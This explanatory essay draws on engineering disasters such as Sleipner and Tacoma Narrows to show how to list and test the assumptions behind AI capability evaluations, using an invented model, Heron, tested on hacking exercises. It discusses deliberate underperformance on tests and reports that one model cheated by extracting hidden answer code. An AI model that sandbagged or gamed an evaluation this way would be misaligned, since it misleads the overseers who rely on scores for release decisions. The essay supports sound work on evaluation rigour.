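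At Sleipner, the warning sign was a comment in a report by the outside reviewer, Veritec, which was concerned about long, narrow elements in the model. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reconstructs the design work from internal company reports and interviews. The design team asked two consultants to look into irregular elements, and the consultants recommended some changes but none to the elements in the tricells. According to a handbook for the software, results were generally good as long as the corners of an element were no more than 45 degrees out of square, and those in the tricells were out by 13 and 26 degrees. But this limit applied only to angles, and Veritec was worried about the ratio of length to width. The team had also filled in the corners of the tricells to shorten the walls, which reduced the number of elements along each wall from six to four, and judged that this would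 not affect the accuracy.

Wackers argues that the team made no error. No rule banned irregular elements, an earlier platform had used similar ones successfully, and the design had passed every review. The fault is much easier to see now than it was in 1988, but the hand calculation was available then and would have exposed the low shear force. The engineers needed to know where to use it, and they relied on the software to check several thousand locations and identify the critical ones. The software did not identify the tricell walls, because it underestimated the force on them and overestimated their strength.

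Norwegian Contractors found the same error in the base of the Draugen platform, which it was building for Shell. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) recounts that the company had eight full-scale sections built for testing, while Shell halted construction and ordered separate analyses from its own staff and from outsiders. After about three months, the analyses agreed with the tests and work resumed. The engineers designed a replacement for Sleipner using hand methods from twenty years earlier, because correcting the software would have taken too long. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), a paper from the research institute that advised Statoil, called for commercial software to warn users automatically about the risk of such errors.

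### Writing down what the model is for

In the opinion piece *Engineering Models*, Alvi (2013), a practising structural engineer, advises colleagues to treat models as "guilty until proven innocent" and to state in writing what a model assumes and what it leaves out. Stating what a model leaves out matters because some assumptions are made without anyone noticing. Petroski gives the example of 1930s suspension bridges in *Reference Guide on Engineering Practice and Methods*, a guide for American judges. Designers explicitly assumed that wind only pushed a bridge deck sideways, and used this to calculate how stiff the deck had to be. They also assumed, without stating or testing it, that wind had no aerodynamic effect on the bridge, and in 1940 wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

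NASA's standard for models and simulations, written after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, requires a record of a model's intended use. The record includes which parts of the real system the model covers, what results to expect, which decisions they will inform, and the intended domain of validation, where the results should match reality. After testing, the team records the domain where they did match. That domain, together with the model's assumptions and limits, determines the permissible uses. Anyone who wants to use the model later must record the proposed use and compare it with the permissible ones.

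NASA refers its modellers to professional guides for methods specific to a field. These include V&V 10, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' guide to verifying and validating models in solid mechanics. NASA's definition of a "referent", adapted from V&V 10, is the data, knowledge or theory with which a model's results are compared. Measurements of the lifted roof at Hartford were a referent in this sense, and the model's results were off by a factor of two.

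NASA also requires a record of every defect in a model from discovery to closure. Such a record at Hartford would have kept the doubled deflection listed as an open problem until somebody dealt with it. But the standard sets no minimum level of credibility for a model. It requires the team to assess and report the model's credibility, and lets whoever uses the results decide whether it is sufficient.

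### Trying to prove the model wrong

A sensitivity study changes the inputs to see how much the answer moves. In Euler's formula, a column 10% longer than assumed is about 17% weaker, so length deserves more care than stiffness, where a 10% error changes the answer by only 10%. At Hartford, the obvious input to vary was the spacing of the braces. Alvi also recommends taking inputs to extreme values. As the length of a column approaches zero, Euler's formula gives an infinite strength, which shows that the formula leaves something out. The crushing calculation fails at the other extreme, giving 2,500 kN for a bar a kilometre long.

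Checks need to be independent of the model's assumptions, not just done by different people. Alvi suggests checking that the forces balance, trying simplified loads, having outside engineers review the work, and investigating any disagreement between models until there is a credible explanation. A simple balance of forces would have caught the Sleipner error. Alvi also suggests averaging the results of several models, which is riskier. For the 1.5 m column, the two simple formulas average about 5,090 kN, twice what the steel can bear. Averaging helps when some models overestimate and others underestimate, but these two formulas never underestimate the column's strength.

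A load test measures the real structure, but how much it proves depends on how the structure might fail. A modest load can reveal that a beam's stiffness is wrong, but it gives much less warning of buckling. At half its Euler load, the slightly bowed 3 m column has bent by only another 3 mm, yet increasing that load by 50% makes the steel yield. Engineers therefore have to test close to the load they care about, or measure small movements and compare them with a prediction. The builders at Hartford carried out a useful load test without planning to when they lifted the frame and measured how far it sagged under its own weight.

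### What a safety factor can hide

The last protection is the safety factor, which covers variations in materials, loads and workmanship as well as errors in the model. It can absorb an unsafe error only up to its own size, and designers can't always make it large. They can't double the thickness of the walls of a platform like Sleipner, for example, because the base has to float and stay upright while tugs tow it out to sea. Designers of such platforms therefore accept rather low factors, which makes the accuracy of their calculations more important.

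Alvi warns that safety factors can also make engineers overconfident. The factors keep a structure standing even when its model is quite wrong, and engineers rarely find out how well the model described that particular structure. Alvi would reduce a safety factor only where engineers can clearly show that the uncertainty has shrunk, and would increase it for unusual structures.

The column example shows how the overconfidence could arise. Suppose an engineer uses the crushing calculation for the 3 m bar, applies a safety factor of two and allows a load of 1,250 kN. The slightly bowed column yields at about 1,450 kN, so its real margin is 16% instead of 100%, but it stands for years, which seems to confirm the method. The engineer then uses the same method for a 4 m column and again allows 1,250 kN, but that column buckles at 1,080 kN even if it is perfectly straight.

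## Writing the assumption list for an AI evaluation

The engineer took four of the assumptions behind the 3 m beam from an established theory and had to find only the rest. AI evaluators have no theory that connects a test score to real-world harm, so they have to derive the whole list from the claim they want to make.

In an invented example, a company plans to release a language model called Heron, and its evaluators worry that someone with no hacking training could use it to take over a small company's file server. They build 12 practice servers, each with a security flaw, and give Heron a command line and standard scanning tools. An attempt succeeds if Heron reads a hidden file on the server. Heron makes five attempts at each server, 60 in all, and every one fails. The evaluators want to report that Heron cannot carry out cyberattacks.

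### The claim in one sentence

That claim is too loose to have definite assumptions. A usable one names the system, the task, the user, the safeguards and the date:

*For six months after its release on 1 March, Heron, with a command line and standard scanning tools and with its refusals switched off, will not enable a person without hacking training to take control of a small company's file server.*

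The tools belong in the sentence because the same model may succeed with better ones. The sentence also mentions refusals because the evaluators switched them off for the test. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this an inability argument, meaning that the system lacks the ability even without safeguards. To count refusals as protection, the company would have to add the assumption that users can't get around them.

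The user and the task define the environment in which harm could happen. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety is meaningful only for a system in a particular environment. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only for a specific function in a specific aeroplane. A general-purpose model has no single environment, so its developer needs a separate claim for each use that causes concern.

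### Working backwards

The evaluators then work backward from the claim to the score, asking at each step how the claim could be false even if the test result is true. The negation of each answer is an assumption.

They begin with the harm. A novice could cause it without looking for a flaw in the server, by having Heron write an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The result of 60 failures would still be correct. The claim therefore assumes that Heron gives a novice no decisive help by any untested route.

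Real servers may also be easier to break into than the practice ones, since a neglected server can have dozens of flaws. Users may find better prompts or tools than the evaluators did. Heron may have deliberately underperformed. Goemans and colleagues list weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance separately. This is sensible because working harder on prompts may fix the first without affecting the second.

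The score can also be misleading. Heron might have taken control of a server without opening the hidden file, which the automatic checker would have recorded as a failure. Or Heron might be able to succeed occasionally but have failed all 60 attempts by chance.

Assumptions tend to enter an argument when the writer splits a claim into parts or replaces it with one that can be tested. Goemans and colleagues build their safety case mainly from these two steps. They split "no cyber risk" into a list of attacks, each with its own claim, and so assume that the list is complete. They also replace "cannot find flaws in real systems" with "failed these exercises", which they can test, and so assume that the exercises resemble real systems in the ways that matter. They attach these assumptions to the argument as "side-claims" and record the ways each could fail as "defeaters".

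*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more mechanical search, borrowed from the hazard studies that engineers carry out on chemical plants. The reviewer applies a fixed set of guidewords to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence. Typical guidewords in hazard studies are "more", "less" and "other than". For Heron, "more" suggests a user who makes more attempts, and "other than" suggests a different tool.

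People will still miss some of their own assumptions. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, which describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) consider unstated assumptions the hardest to find and probably the most fruitful. In a later book of the same name, Dewar recommends showing outsiders the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." A fresh reader is then inclined to add something that seems obvious, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical assumptions turn up this way.

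Each entry should also state the specific condition the claim depends on. Here, the condition is that real servers of this kind are no easier to break into than the practice servers. "The practice servers are realistic" doesn't specify this, just as "the wood is uniform" wouldn't specify what the claim about the shelf needs.

### Barnett and Thiergart's ten assumptions

Evaluators can compare their own list with published ones. *Safety Cases* (2024) set out the premises of an inability argument in March of that year. One is that fine-tuning, meaning further training on the task, reliably brings out the ability in question. Another is that the system will stay incapable even as it learns or as people modify it after release. Barnett and Thiergart followed later in 2024 with what may be the first list devoted to the assumptions of evaluations themselves. Three of its entries concern tests of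 existing models:

- **Threat coverage.** The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the system could cause harm.
- **Proxy task validity.** A system that cannot do the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task it stands for.
- **Adequate elicitation.** The evaluators have brought out the abilities that matter for the threat.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can plausibly justify these assumptions when the danger is people misusing a system, but not when it is a highly capable system acting on its own. People who know how criminals break into networks can list the likely routes, and a well-funded evaluator can put more work into prompts and tools than most criminals would. But an autonomous system might find a route that no expert has thought of, and it might have reasons to do badly on the test. *Safety Cases* similarly includes the premise that the people looking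 for dangerous strategies must be able to compete with both the users and the AI systems.

Threat coverage should be questioned even when the dangers are familiar. Bloomfield and Rushby report that investigators have traced all accidents of modern aircraft to flaws in the safety requirements, and none to a failure to verify that a system met them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

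The other seven assumptions apply when a developer uses tests of today's model to argue that a future model will also be safe. Such arguments rely on precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one.

- **Coverage of future threats.** The evaluators have considered the ways in which a more capable system could cause harm.
- **Necessity of the precursor.** No system can acquire the dangerous ability without first having the precursor.
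- **Validity of the precursor's proxy tasks.** A system that fails them lacks the precursor.
- **Adequate elicitation of the precursor.** The evaluators would have brought it out if it were there.
- **A sufficient gap in computing power.** Developers must add enough computing power between the precursor and the dangerous ability for evaluators to notice the precursor in time.
- **Tracking of inputs.** The developer keeps account of everything that makes models more capable, including better algorithms and tools as well as computing power.
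- **Accurate forecasts.** The developer can predict how far those inputs will raise the model's abilities.

A forecast by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, shows how much can depend on the last two. In November 2025 METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled humans that long. METR extended the trend to a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026, and set 20 hours as a conservative ceiling for the following six months. It judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was considering. The forecast assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power, and METR acknowledged that it could not rule out either.

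Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They do not present their ten assumptions as a complete list. For example, none of the ten covers chance or a faulty checker, and both belong on Heron's list.

### When failing a proxy task supports safety

Picking the lock is enough to get into a house, but a burglar who can't do it may still break a window, so failing a lock-picking test doesn't show that someone is harmless. Someone who can't get through any door, window or other opening can't burgle the house.

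When an evaluation uses a proxy task, a system's failure supports a claim of safety only if the harm requires the ability to do that task. If the ability is sufficient for the harm but not necessary, success is alarming, but failure is weak evidence of safety because the system might cause the harm in another way.

In practice necessity is a matter of degree, and a simple inequality shows what a small departure costs. Let p be the chance that Heron could do the proxy task on a given attempt, and h the chance that the attempt leads to the real harm. Let e be the chance of harm on those attempts where Heron could not have done the proxy task. Harm that comes with success at the proxy task can't be more frequent than p, and the rest has a probability of (1 − p)e. So

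h ≤ p + (1 − p) e

If the proxy task is strictly necessary, e is zero and h cannot exceed p. If p is 4.9% and e is 10%, the limit on h rises to about 14%, and further failures at the proxy task cannot bring that limit below 10%.

For Heron, the trick email makes e larger than zero. The evaluators can add a test for that route or narrow the claim to break-ins through software flaws. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest ways of causing harm. They reason that a system too weak for those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This is also a claim of necessity, so the reviewer should check whether the supposedly harder attacks need every skill that the easy ones do.

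Failing an easy proxy task is the most convincing evidence that a system can't do the real task, because it is hard to see how anyone could do the real task without being able to do the easy one. But as models improve, they pass the easy tasks, and evaluators have to rely on harder ones that are less clearly necessary for the real task.

Researchers often test whether a proxy task *predicts* performance on the real task, rather than whether passing it is necessary for the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes an index of how similar tasks are. Before researchers extend findings to dissimilar tasks, a proxy task would have to predict results on similar ones well, for example with an R² above 0.25 (more than a quarter of the variation). That is useful evidence, but even with a much higher R², a system could fail the proxy task and still be able to do harm. To test necessity,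 evaluators should give people or systems that failed the proxy task a more realistic version of the real task. A single success would show that passing the proxy task is not strictly necessary.

### What 60 failures are worth

Suppose that Heron succeeds at a fraction q of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance of 60 failures in a row is then (1 − q)^60, which falls to 5% when

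q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The 95% upper bound on Heron's success rate is 4.9%. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alarms from software that detects AI-written text, and states the formula's conditions. Testers must fix the number of trials in advance, since stopping when the results look good requires a different method. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many repeated tests, not the probability that the true rate lies below a particular bound. Testers need 2,995 trials with no events to get the bound below 0.1%.

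The 4.9% bound from sixty failures applies to a user who makes one attempt. As with the simulated break-in, a user who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a chance above 99% of succeeding at least once. To show that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5%, the evaluators would need about 5,840 failures in a row, or roughly 58 for every attempt the user can make.

Heron's attempts may not have been independent, because it made five at each of 12 servers. If a server that defeats Heron once defeats it every time, the four repeats add no information, and the test amounts to 12 trials:

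q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

In this case, up to 22% of similar servers could be vulnerable to Heron on every attempt. Retrying the same server would not help an attacker, but trying others would.

The 60 results can't show which figure is right, because when every attempt fails, repeats agree whether or not they are independent. The evaluators could run Heron on easier servers, where it sometimes succeeds, and check whether repeated attempts at the same server tend to have the same result. Without such evidence they should use 22%, which is a valid bound for a first attempt either way, if the 12 servers are a random sample of the kind of server the claim covers.

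Sixty failures don't prove whether Heron has the ability at all. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the same statistical method to samples of model output, found that the lower bound was zero when no harmful output appeared.

All these figures describe the set-up the evaluators tested. If elicitation was weak, a user with better prompts or an extra tool has a different success rate, and the 60 failures put no upper limit on it. More attempts with the weak set-up would lower the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to that user.

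### Filling in the columns

The list has the same columns as the beam table, but the kind of evidence depends on the assumption. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a study in which language models identified the medical condition in 95% of cases when given complete descriptions written by doctors. When members of the public consulted the models, the figure was 34%. Raman and colleagues relaxed the assumptions one at a time. Accuracy fell to 83% with patients' own descriptions, then to 64% with conversations over several turns. They attribute the last 30 points to what people did with the answers, which no test of the model alone could have measured. The drop attributed to each assumption depends on the order in which they are relaxed, so the figures are only a guide to which assumption to test first.

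Raman and colleagues also divide the work. On their "BenchmarkCard", the designer of a test records once how it works, for instance that each question is a single message with all the facts in it. Anyone who wants to rely on the results then adds whether that holds in their own setting. For Heron, the evaluators know how the test worked, and the company's product team knows how many attempts the website will allow.

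The list should show when the only evidence for an assumption is someone's word. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a table of five key assumptions beside OpenAI's assurances about them. One assumption is that training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information. METR states that it did not independently verify the assurances and took them to be true. It had introduced this kind of "assurance checklist" with its evaluation of GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

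Recording the direction of error is easiest when the evaluator can calculate the result with and without the assumption. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. The standard practice understates the model's capability, which is an unsafe error, if the model could also have done those tasks honestly. METR considered none of the three estimates robust and based its conclusions partly on other benchmarks and the general trend. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had moved the estimate only from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which did not change the conclusions. The assumption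 went from harmless to decisive in the seven months between these models, so evaluators need to check an old list before reusing it.

### The list for Heron

After these steps, the evaluators can no longer defend their original sentence. They replace "will not enable a person without hacking training to take control" with the narrower claim that such a person has at most a 22% chance of breaking into a small company's file server through a software flaw on the first attempt. The system, safeguards and dates stay the same. Both the model and the evidence in the table are invented.

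| Assumption | Evidence | Range | Error if it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron gives a novice no decisive help by other routes, such as trick emails | None yet | Not established | Unsafe for the release decision | A novice obtains a password with Heron's help in a trial |
| Breaking in through a software flaw requires the skills in the practice task | Three outside experts traced the known methods step by step | Flaws in the server's own software | Unsafe | A system fails the practice task but breaks into a copy of a real server |
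| Real servers are no easier than the practice servers | Experts compared them with 20 real servers | Servers updated within the past year | Unsafe if real servers are easier, conservative if harder | Heron breaks into a copy of a real server |
| The 12 practice servers are a fair sample | Random choice from a pool of 80 | First attempts; bound of 22% | Unsafe if the sample is too hard | More than 22% of first attempts succeed on a large new sample |
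| A user makes only one attempt | None; the website sets no limit | One attempt at one server | Unsafe | Logs show repeated attempts |
| Users get no more out of Heron than the evaluators did | Two weeks of work on prompts and tools | Command line and standard scanning tools | Unsafe | Another set-up succeeds at a practice server |
| A novice working with Heron does no better than Heron alone | Five novices each spent a day with it and failed | People without hacking training | Unsafe if people help it past obstacles, conservative if they hold it back | A novice succeeds where Heron alone failed |
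| Heron did not deliberately underperform | Reviewers read its reasoning in all 60 attempts | Tested version only; weak evidence | Unsafe | Success rate jumps after brief further training |
| The checker catches every success | Staff reviewed 20 recorded failures | All methods of gaining control | Unsafe | A review finds that Heron controlled a server without opening the hidden file |
| The released model is the tested one | Engineers compared the files on release day | Until the first update, or six months | Unsafe if the new version is more capable | Any change to the model or its tools |

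Nearly every error in this table is unsafe, whereas a few in the beam table were conservative. An evaluator who wants to show that an ability is absent can go wrong wherever the test might have missed it, and such errors tend to add up rather than cancel.

Two rows have no supporting evidence, and both matter for the release. The company can test the trick emails and limit the number of attempts, or it can treat Heron as capable of the attack and rely on safeguards. The safeguards would then need their own claim and assumption list.

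### Common faults

Vague entries are the easiest to write. Penn State's *Assumptions*, a handout for engineering students, gives "The welds are sufficiently strong" as an example of a bad assumption. It tells students to delete the line and, if they don't intend to design the weld, to say so under warnings. In an AI evaluation, "Elicitation was adequate" has the same defect, because it assumes what the evaluators were supposed to show. It also leaves out what they tried. An entry such as "Two weeks of work with these tools, and no further training" is specific enough for a reader to dispute.

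Other entries are untestable. "The evaluators considered all threats" is one, because no search can prove that nothing is missing. Goemans and colleagues openly leave some claims of completeness in the argument as assumptions without evidence. It is better to name an event that would count against the entry, such as an outside expert finding a new route within a week. Dewar and colleagues call such events signposts and require them to be unambiguous. A signpost must also be likely to appear if the assumption is false. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but added that it might not have found direct evidence even if the model had been underperforming deliberately. Heron's table therefore lists a jump in the success rate after further training, which evaluators could detect without direct evidence of intent.

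Entries with no consequence make a list long and hide the ones that matter. Dewar and colleagues count an assumption as important only if its negation would significantly change the plan. One Army concept assumed that American forces would fight alongside allies and that the Army's long-range weapons would work. Fighting without allies would have left the concept intact, but ineffective weapons would have undermined it. For an evaluation, the writer can suppose that an entry is false and remove it if the claim, its range and the release decision all stay the same. Dewar and colleagues advise erring on the side of inclusion at first, although they consider 2,000 assumptions clearly too many.

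A table can avoid all these faults and still support the wrong decision. As *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out, completing a documentation checklist does not establish that the evidence justifies the use. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a safety argument holds only because its writers have narrowed the system boundary. The Heron evaluators narrowed their claim to a first attempt through a software flaw, which is honest as long as the company makes its decision under the same conditions. If it releases Heron with unlimited attempts and cites the 22%, it is relying on a claim its evaluators did not make.

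## Checking that a score measures the ability it is said to measure

Evaluators usually score a system by the fraction of questions it answers correctly. Jo and Wilson argue that this simple average relies on a statistical model, much as the beam formula My/I relies on the assumption that cross sections stay plane. The model comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities with tests, and AI systems violate its assumptions in ways that people seldom do.

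### What an average assumes

Classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The theory assumes that the error is zero on average and unrelated to θ. A pupil may misread one question and guess the next correctly, but over a long test these errors cancel out, and the average approaches the true score. Averaging also gives every question the same weight.

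Item response theory drops the equal weights. It treats ability as a hidden quantity and infers it from which questions a system answered correctly. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is ability on an open-ended scale instead of a percentage. The difficulty b is the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of answering the question correctly. The discrimination a sets how sharply that chance rises with ability around b. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also describes a version with a third parameter that accounts for lucky guesses.

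Suppose a test has four questions, all of difficulty 0. Two discriminate sharply (a = 2) and two weakly (a = 0.5). System A gets the sharp pair right and the weak pair wrong, and system B does the reverse, so both score 50%. Write x = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most likely ability is the one that satisfies

Σ a x = Σ a σ(a(θ − b))

For A the left side is 2 + 2 = 4, so 4 = 4σ(2θ) + σ(θ/2), which gives θ ≈ 0.86. For B the left side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives θ ≈ −0.86. On a fresh question like the sharp pair, the theory predicts that A will succeed 85% of the time and B 15%. If the developer had decided to add safeguards above an ability of 0.5, the plain average would lead to an unsafe error, because it would not show that A had passed that point.

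If all four questions discriminated equally, A and B would get the same ability estimate θ, even if A had solved the hard ones and B the easy ones. Difficulty does affect θ when systems take different tests. A system that gets half the questions right at difficulty 0 has an ability of 0, and one that gets half right at difficulty 2 has an ability of 2.

To use item response theory, the evaluator needs to estimate a and b for each question from the answers of many other systems. The version above also assumes a single ability, but *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can differ systematically in which questions favour them.

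### Errors that don't average out

Both theories treat whatever they leave out as random noise. Jo and Wilson think this is fairly reasonable for people but wrong for current AI systems, whose answers shift with things that have little to do with the question. For AI, they write the score on question i as

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + ε_i

The term s(x_i) is the effect of the question's wording, r(h) is the effect of settings such as the randomness of the output, g(c) is the effect of context such as the developer's standing instructions, and only ε_i behaves like random error.

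Suppose the format of a test's questions consistently lowers a system's score by eight points. The loss is hard to tell from chance with 100 questions, while 10,000 questions give the evaluator a very precise score that is still eight points too low. A confidence interval like the AAIMES Network's doesn't account for this kind of error.

Such errors are likely because each benchmark question normally has one wording and the same team writes every question, so wording can shift the scores on many questions in the same direction. An evaluator can average over many rewordings of each question. Jo and Wilson show that, as the number of rewordings grows, the result approaches the true score plus the average bias of the rewordings. Averaging therefore helps only if the rewordings are closer than the original to what real users would type, which nobody knows exactly. This assumption is weaker than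 the one the evaluator started with, and should replace it on the list.

### Seven models under four theories

To see how much the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They used eight tasks, including finding a rhyme, spotting sarcasm and judging whether an argument is valid, and asked each question in 20 formats.

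Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on the model and the task. On rhyming questions, the larger Qwen and Gemma models scored higher on the original wording than on average over rewordings, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored lower. On questions about causes, smaller Qwen and Gemma models beat larger ones from the same family on the original wording, but the larger ones did better on average over rewordings.

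They then analysed the reworded results under four theories. The first two were averaging and item response theory, each with a term for wording. The third, a cognitive diagnostic model, treats ability as a set of separate skills, and in their version answering a question requires all the skills assigned to it. The fourth, a Bayesian network skill model, adds links between skills, so that weakness in one can explain weakness in another.

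Averaging and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory distinguished some models that averaging could not, and it used fewer questions. One Qwen model was equally accurate on sarcasm and another task, but its inferred ability was lower on sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

The two skill theories differed more seriously. Several AI models did badly at recommending films, which the cognitive diagnostic model could attribute only to weak social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge and attributed much of the failure to gaps in it, so it gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning on the same answers. A hacking evaluation could have the same problem. When a system fails an exercise, the evaluator might attribute the failure to poor planning or to ignorance of one tool. This matters because an attacker could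 supply the missing knowledge far more easily than the planning.

These were small models, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. In a brief follow-up with GPT-4.1, Jo and Wilson found differences of up to about 8 points on the film task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores on the American law school admission test stayed within two points across three prompts. Those prompts changed the instructions around the questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the input without changing its meaning and found that average performance could fall by up to about 21%. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a general knowledge test by roughly 2%.

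Some apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the grading. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who traced much of it to crude software for extracting answers and found that model rankings agreed across prompts once a language model did the grading. But AI graders are sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded a grader's instructions five ways, and on one task GPT-4o ranged from first to third place among four models. An evaluator has to measure the effect of wording on the system and test in question, rather than cite a study of another system.

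### The Evaluation Card, and whether anyone needs it

Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators fill in an Evaluation Card with four parts. (Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, use the name for a system that gathers published results into one record.) The first part states what a higher score should mean. The second states whether the tasks have a structure, such as different questions requiring separate skills. The third lists the sources of systematic variation and whether the evaluator averaged over them or held them fixed. The fourth reports whether the conclusion still holds under another plausible theory of capability.

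The card's first entry for Heron, the invented model of the previous section, would be the share of practice servers it can break into. The second might distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it. The third would record that the evaluators used one set of instructions, so their result applies only to those instructions. For the fourth, the evaluators might score partial progress on each server and check whether Heron still looks incapable. The card doesn't cover whether an error would overstate or understate the model's ability, or what would reveal the error, so it can contribute to an assumption list but can't replace one.

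Jo and Wilson accept that benchmarks can be used as engineering heuristics, which help people improve a system quickly, but they argue that anyone who uses one this way has already decided which variation counts as noise. An average is easy to compute and explain, and developers who take this approach accept some vagueness about its meaning as long as it tracks later performance or their own judgement. Many would think these checks unnecessary. Writing down what they count as noise need not slow them, and it helps when other people reuse the score for another purpose.

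The heuristic view is strongest for comparisons. If a faulty test lowers the scores of last week's version and this week's version by eight points each, the developer still learns which is better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update to this set of very hard mathematics problems dealt with errors in 42% of them. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. Errors like these could still put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold, because the threshold applies to the score itself. Faulty tests can also distort comparisons, as in Jo and Wilson's experiment, where the original wordings favoured some models over others.

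### Rewording and repetition

The easiest check is to repeat a question, both in the same words and in different ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. Each of 18 models attempted every question six times.

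On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The consistency score is much stricter. It estimates the chance that a model gets 16 attempts in a row right, four at each question in a family. If c of the six attempts at a question were correct, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Five correct attempts out of six give 5/15, or one third, so a single slip is expensive. The score for a family multiplies this figure over its four questions. The five best models averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on consistency, partly because it refused some of the questions.

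The results also suggest that errors are not random. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of failing, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did far better because their failures clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. In one family of four questions, 15 of the models failed the same variant, which more attempts at the original question would not have revealed. That variant accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

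Settings mattered as well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a consistency score of 35.3% when it reasoned briefly and 67.6% at its highest setting.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made some model fail, so 86% isn't an estimate of reliability in ordinary use. Their work does show that the right figure depends on the claim being tested. In nearly every family, the best models got at least one of 16 attempts right. To show that a system cannot do something dangerous, an evaluator should look at this higher figure, since one success may be enough. The consistency score is needed to show that a system will always do something, such as stop when told to. The single-try average understates the risk in both cases.

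The assumption that wording doesn't matter fails when rewording the instructions changes the score enough to change the decision. Suppose a company will add safeguards if its model solves at least 40% of a set of tasks. The model solves 34% with the original instructions, but between 30% and 43% when the evaluators reword them. The 34% score can't support a claim that the model is below the threshold. If all the rewordings had produced scores between 32% and 36%, the assumption would have held for wordings of that kind.

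### Leaked questions and faulty graders

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from problem reports in 12 open-source projects. The system receives the report and the code and has to write a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three engineers reviewed each task, and developers widely used it to measure progress. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

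*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required solutions to match details of the original fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description left out. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description.

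The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. A system that could do every fair task but none of those 82 would score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

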